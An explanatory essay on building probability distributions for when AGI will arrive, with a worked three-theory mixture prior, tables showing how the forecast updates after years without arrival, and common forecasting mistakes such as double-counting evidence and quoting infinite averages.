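In his essay for Forethought, Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud and plan for it, but as the mist thickens they cannot say exactly when they entered it. He concludes that a vague threshold is much less useful close up than from a distance.

The gap between two thresholds can also be very uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates how long AI will take to get from genius level to the kind of superintelligence the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes, giving a 25% chance of less than two years, a 50% chance of less than ten and a 75% chance of less than fifty. A forecaster who switched from the easier threshold to the harder one might therefore need to make the date later by less than two years or by more than fifty.

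The worked example below defines arrival as the first AI system that could replace 99% of the jobs people now do fully remotely. It assumes this has not happened by the end of 2026 and measures time from then.

### Choosing a shape

An exponential prior is suitable when someone has measured the event's rate from many past cases. It is also a good approximation for forecasts of only the next year or two, because the estimated rate has little time to change.

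A heavy-tailed prior suits an event of unknown difficulty. Davidson recommends his heavy-tailed priors when the evidence suggests neither a particular date nor a deadline. He suggests they could apply to a socialist revolution in the United States, but not to the next British general election, which has a deadline.

When a heavy-tailed prior is forced to fit a deadline, more confidence in the deadline makes an almost immediate arrival more likely, which is not what the forecaster meant. Davidson supposes that someone is sure AGI needs more than 10²⁰ computing operations, and 90% sure that it needs no more than 10⁴⁰. If the prior has one virtual success and each factor of ten counts as a trial, it must put half of its probability on the first 2.2 of the twenty factors. If the forecaster becomes 95% sure of the upper limit, half of the probability falls within roughly the first factor. Spreading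 the probability evenly over the range avoids this problem.

A mixture suits someone who thinks current methods may be enough but isn't sure, because no single constant rate describes both possibilities. 80,000 Hours describes both. If recent trends continue, AI could do most remote work by the early 2030s. Alternatively, AI might keep failing at long, ill-defined tasks whose results are hard to check, and remain a tool.

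A forecaster can also combine experts' forecasts. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to combine the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, whose medians were far apart. Each year that passes without AI arriving should then shift weight away from the expert who gave arrival in that year the highest probability.

Participants in a forum thread, *What's a good probability distribution family*, suggest several other distributions for AGI. One calls the lognormal a good first guess but thinks its tails are too small at both ends, and offers the log-logistic as a heavier-tailed alternative. A log-logistic with shape parameter 1 is the same as a Lomax with α = 1. The same participant lists the Erlang distribution, which describes the wait until a fixed number of random events have happened, as in the earlier example with three research steps. Its hazard rises towards a constant, so its tail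 is thin. Choosing one of these families therefore also means choosing how the hazard behaves in the long run.

That participant guesses that even the best forecast, built from causes such as hardware and economics, would beat a simple formula by only one or two bits, which means giving the actual date two to four times as much probability. This guess suggests that a forecaster should not spend too long choosing between similar curves.

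Another participant in the thread argues that the probability of AGI grows exponentially, for example from 10% by 2030 to 50% by 2035 and 99% by 2040. These figures imply a yearly chance of 11% between 2030 and 2035 and 54% in the five years after that. Someone points out in reply that the growth rate is uncertain too, so the forecaster should mix many such curves, which makes 99% by 2040 very hard to justify. The same objection applies to treating a constant yearly chance as known.

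### A mixture from the end of 2026

Suppose the forecaster considers three theories. Under the current-methods theory, existing approaches are enough and AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year. Under the missing-ideas theory, AI needs new ideas and nobody knows how hard they are to find, so the forecaster uses a Lomax prior with α = 1 and β = 30, which has a median of thirty years. Under the third theory, AI never arrives, because it is impossible, a catastrophe ends research, or governments permanently ban it.

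The forecaster gives these theories weights of 50%, 45% and 5%. The weights and rates are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with them can replace them in the formula:

S(t) = 0.5 × 0.8ᵗ + 0.45 × 30/(30 + t) + 0.05.

In the first year, the current-methods theory contributes half of 20%, or 10 percentage points. The missing-ideas theory contributes 45% of 1/31, or 1.5 points. The probability of arrival in the next year is therefore 11.5%.

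| Silent years | Next-year probability | Arrival within ten years from then | Median remaining time | Weight on current methods | Weight on never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5% | 56% | 7.6 years | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 10.6% | 52% | 8.9 years | 45% | 6% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 39% | 19.5 years | 27% | 8% |
| 10 | 4.3% | 26% | 39 years | 12% | 11% |

To get the row for five silent years, the forecaster multiplies each theory's weight by the probability it gives to five silent years. That probability is 33% for current methods, 86% for missing ideas and 100% for never. The results are 16.4, 38.6 and 5 percentage points, which add up to 60. Dividing each by 60 gives the new weights.

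If five years pass without AI arriving, the median date moves from August 2034 to the middle of 2051, and the probability of arrival by the end of 2036 drops from 56% to 26%. A forecaster who finds either shift too large should change the prior now, for example by lowering the 20% rate.

Davidson offers another check: he considers it unreasonable to make AGI ten times as likely in the 2050s as in the 2060s, since nobody knows enough to justify such a sharp drop. The worked mixture gives 56% to its first ten years and 11.5% to the next ten, a ratio of about five, which is steep but within his limit.

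#### Comparison with single priors

The next table compares the mixture with an exponential and a Lomax (α = 1, β = 7.6) that have the same median at the start.

| Prior | Next-year probability at the start | After 5 silent years | After 10 | Median remaining time after 5 silent years | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 19.5 years | 39 years |
| Exponential | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 7.6 years | 7.6 years |
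| Lomax | 11.6% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 12.6 years | 17.6 years |

The Lomax and the mixture give almost the same probability of AI arriving within the next year, both at the start and after five years without it. But after those five years their median remaining times differ by seven years, because most of the mixture's weight is then on the missing-ideas theory, whose own median remaining time has reached 35 years, and on the possibility that AI never arrives.

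For a forecast covering only the next two years, the mixture isn't worth the extra work. An exponential with the same first-year chance of arrival, 11.5%, gives a 22% chance within two years, while the mixture gives 21%. Over ten years, though, the exponential gives 70% and the mixture 56%.

Waiting will not show which of the three priors in the table was the best choice, because ten years without AI arriving are about equally likely under each: 44% under the mixture, 40% under the exponential and 43% under the Lomax. The forecaster has to choose among them by argument, even though the choice determines what they will believe in 2036.

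### Changing the assumptions

The next table keeps 5% on never and changes the balance between the other two theories.

| Weights on current methods, missing ideas and never | Next-year probability at the start | After 5 silent years | After 10 | Median remaining time at the start | After 5 silent years | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20/75/5 | 6.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 20 years | 33 years | 44 years |
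| 50/45/5 | 11.5% | 7.3% | 4.3% | 7.6 years | 19.5 years | 39 years |
| 80/15/5 | 16.5% | 12.7% | 8.0% | 4.1 years | 6.5 years | 21 years |

The forecaster who starts with 80% on current methods changes their mind late. Their median remaining time grows by less than two and a half years during the first five years without AI, then more than triples during the next five. After five years they still put 59% on current methods, so they expect AI fairly soon. After ten, they put only 35% on them.

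The forecasters' medians also get closer together. The most cautious forecaster's median is five times the most optimistic one's at the start, but only about twice as long after ten years without AI arriving. Their next-year probabilities stay about a factor of three apart.

The difficulty of finding the missing ideas affects the median even more. If the forecaster replaces the 30 in the Lomax part with 369, the figure that Davidson's central calendar-year prior implies at the end of 2026, the median remaining time starts at 15 years and rises to 221 years after five years without AI's arrival. The probability of arrival within ten years changes much less, from 39% to 24%. A forecaster who is unsure about the slow theory should therefore report the ten-year probability and be wary of the median.

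Raising the weight on "never" from 5% to 10%, and lowering the weight on "missing ideas" to match, has a smaller effect. After five years without AI arriving, it lowers the probability of arrival in the next year from 7.3% to 7.0% and lengthens the median remaining time from 19.5 to 24 years.

All of these versions keep the chance under current methods at 20% a year indefinitely. Patel, who calls AGI timelines "very lognormal" in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), expects the yearly chance to drop after this decade. If the 20% chance lasts until the end of 2030 and then falls to 5% a year, the median at the start rises from 7.6 to 12.5 years. After five years without AI arriving, the probability that it arrives in the following year is 3.2% instead of 7.3%.

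### Forecasts with two peaks

The worked mixture has only one peak, at the very start, because a breakthrough that could come in any year adds a long downward slope to the curve. People who think that either current methods will work or the field will need a breakthrough sometimes imagine a second peak, but that requires a reason to expect arrival around some later period, such as when simulating a whole human brain on a computer might become practical.

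One answer in *What's a good probability distribution family* is a mixture of lognormals, which can have two peaks. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to two lognormals with σ = 0.5, one with a median of five years and the other with a median of forty. About two-thirds of the first lies between 3 and 8 years, and about two-thirds of the second between 24 and 66. The probability that AI arrives in the next year is then about 10% after four years without it, 1.3% after fifteen and 3.9% after forty.

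The median of this forecast is 14 years, which falls in the gap between the peaks, when arrival is especially unlikely. It is also very sensitive to the weights. Moving five percentage points to the earlier peak shortens it to under ten years, and moving five points to the later peak lengthens it to almost 21. Hardly anyone knows their own beliefs to within five points, so a forecaster with this view should give the two periods and their weights rather than a single median.

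This forecaster should also expect the probability of AI arriving in the next year to rise again after a long fall. If fifteen years pass without AI, they should not conclude that this probability will keep falling, as it would under a Lomax prior.

### Common mistakes

#### Counting past silence twice

The forecaster in this example chose β = 30 at the end of 2026, already knowing that seventy years of research had not produced AI. Adding those seventy years to β would count them twice and raise β to 100. The first-year chance of AI under the missing-ideas theory would then fall from 3.2% to 1.0%, and the median remaining time after five more years without AI would rise from 19.5 to 61 years.

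The same error can happen with Davidson's priors. With one virtual success and a first-trial probability of 1/10, ten failures lower the probability to 1/20. Someone who starts at 1/20 because of those ten failures and then counts them again gets 1/30.

Initial weights can also double-count evidence. If a forecaster starts the calculation in 1956 but gives a theory a low initial weight because it predicted AGI by 1980, the later update will penalise the theory again for the same failure. The usual sign of double counting is a forecast that drops on the day the forecaster adopts it, although nothing has happened. Writing the date of the underlying evidence next to each number prevents most cases.

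#### Quoting an average that does not exist

The forum post *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* says that people often claim to have "a two-year AGI timeline" without explaining what the two years measure. The average wait, which a listener may assume they mean, is infinite or undefined if there is any chance that AGI never arrives. According to the post, most people probably mean the median. One commenter usually thinks of the most likely date instead, which tends to be earlier than the median.

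In the worked mixture, the most likely arrival time is now, the median is 7.6 years away and the average is infinite. The average would be infinite even without the 5% probability of never, because a Lomax distribution with α = 1 has an infinite average. A computer calculation may still give an ordinary-looking number, because the program limits how long a wait can be. For the missing-ideas part, counting every wait of more than 100 years as exactly 100 gives an average of 44 years. A limit of 1,000 years gives 106, and a limit of 10,000 gives 174. An average that keeps growing with the limit is a sign that the forecaster should use a median or another percentile.

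Carefully chosen percentiles may not determine the average. A lognormal and a log-logistic distribution can both match Astral Codex Ten's percentiles of 2, 10 and 50 years exactly, but the lognormal's average is 172 years and the log-logistic's is infinite.

The rule that something will last "as long again" is similarly ambiguous, because it could refer to the average or the median remaining wait. Ord shows that only a Pareto distribution with exponent 2 makes the average remaining wait always equal the time already waited, while only one with exponent 1 does so for the median. With exponent 2, the median remaining wait is 41% of the time already waited.

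#### Treating a later median as proof of a bad forecast

If AI has not arrived by the end of 2031, the forecaster's median arrival date will be about seventeen years later than it was five years earlier. The forecaster originally gave a 60% chance that AI would not arrive in those five years, so this revision was the most likely outcome and would not be an admission of error.

Ord writes that most people treat a named year as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He expects such complaints in 2027, because many people took the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction, though it was meant to illustrate how AI might arrive early. A forecaster who publishes a median date should therefore also say that there is, by definition, a 50% chance that AI will not have arrived by then.

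A fairer test compares the probabilities that different forecasters gave to what happened. Under the three sets of weights above, the probability of five years without AI is 76%, 60% and 44%. Five such years would therefore favour the most cautious forecaster over the most optimistic by a factor of 1.7, which is weak evidence. The current-methods theory is easier to test on its own, because it gives fourteen years without AI a probability of only 4%. If AI had not arrived by the end of 2040, anyone still fully confident in that theory would have good reason to doubt it.

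#### Extending a tail far beyond any data

Some insects, frogs and rodents die in large numbers when young, so for much of their lives the survivors' expected remaining lifespan grows with age. Ord notes that this may stop at great ages, when accumulated damage raises the death rate. An observer with data only on young animals might fit a heavy-tailed distribution and predict that a few frogs would live for centuries. Ord advises caution with extreme percentiles and very long waits because something the forecaster has not modelled may similarly cut off the tail.

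Davidson's priors can put a lot of probability on very distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance that AGI takes more than 10,000 years is 3% with one virtual success and 12% with half of one. In another version, he counts percentage increases in total research and assumes that the number of researchers grows by 4.3% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. The chance that AGI takes more than 1.2 million years is then 41%. Davidson says he has no strong intuitions about probabilities so far out. The 41% depends on people continuing AI research at the same level for over a million years, an assumption that evidence from the past seventy years can't support.

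The worked mixture has the same weakness on a smaller scale. It puts 1.3% on arrival after the year 3026, a figure that comes entirely from the formula for the Lomax curve. The forecaster can avoid giving such a figure by stopping at a date they can reason about and grouping any later arrival with no arrival at all. Here, they could give an 85% chance of arrival within a century and a 15% chance of later arrival or none.
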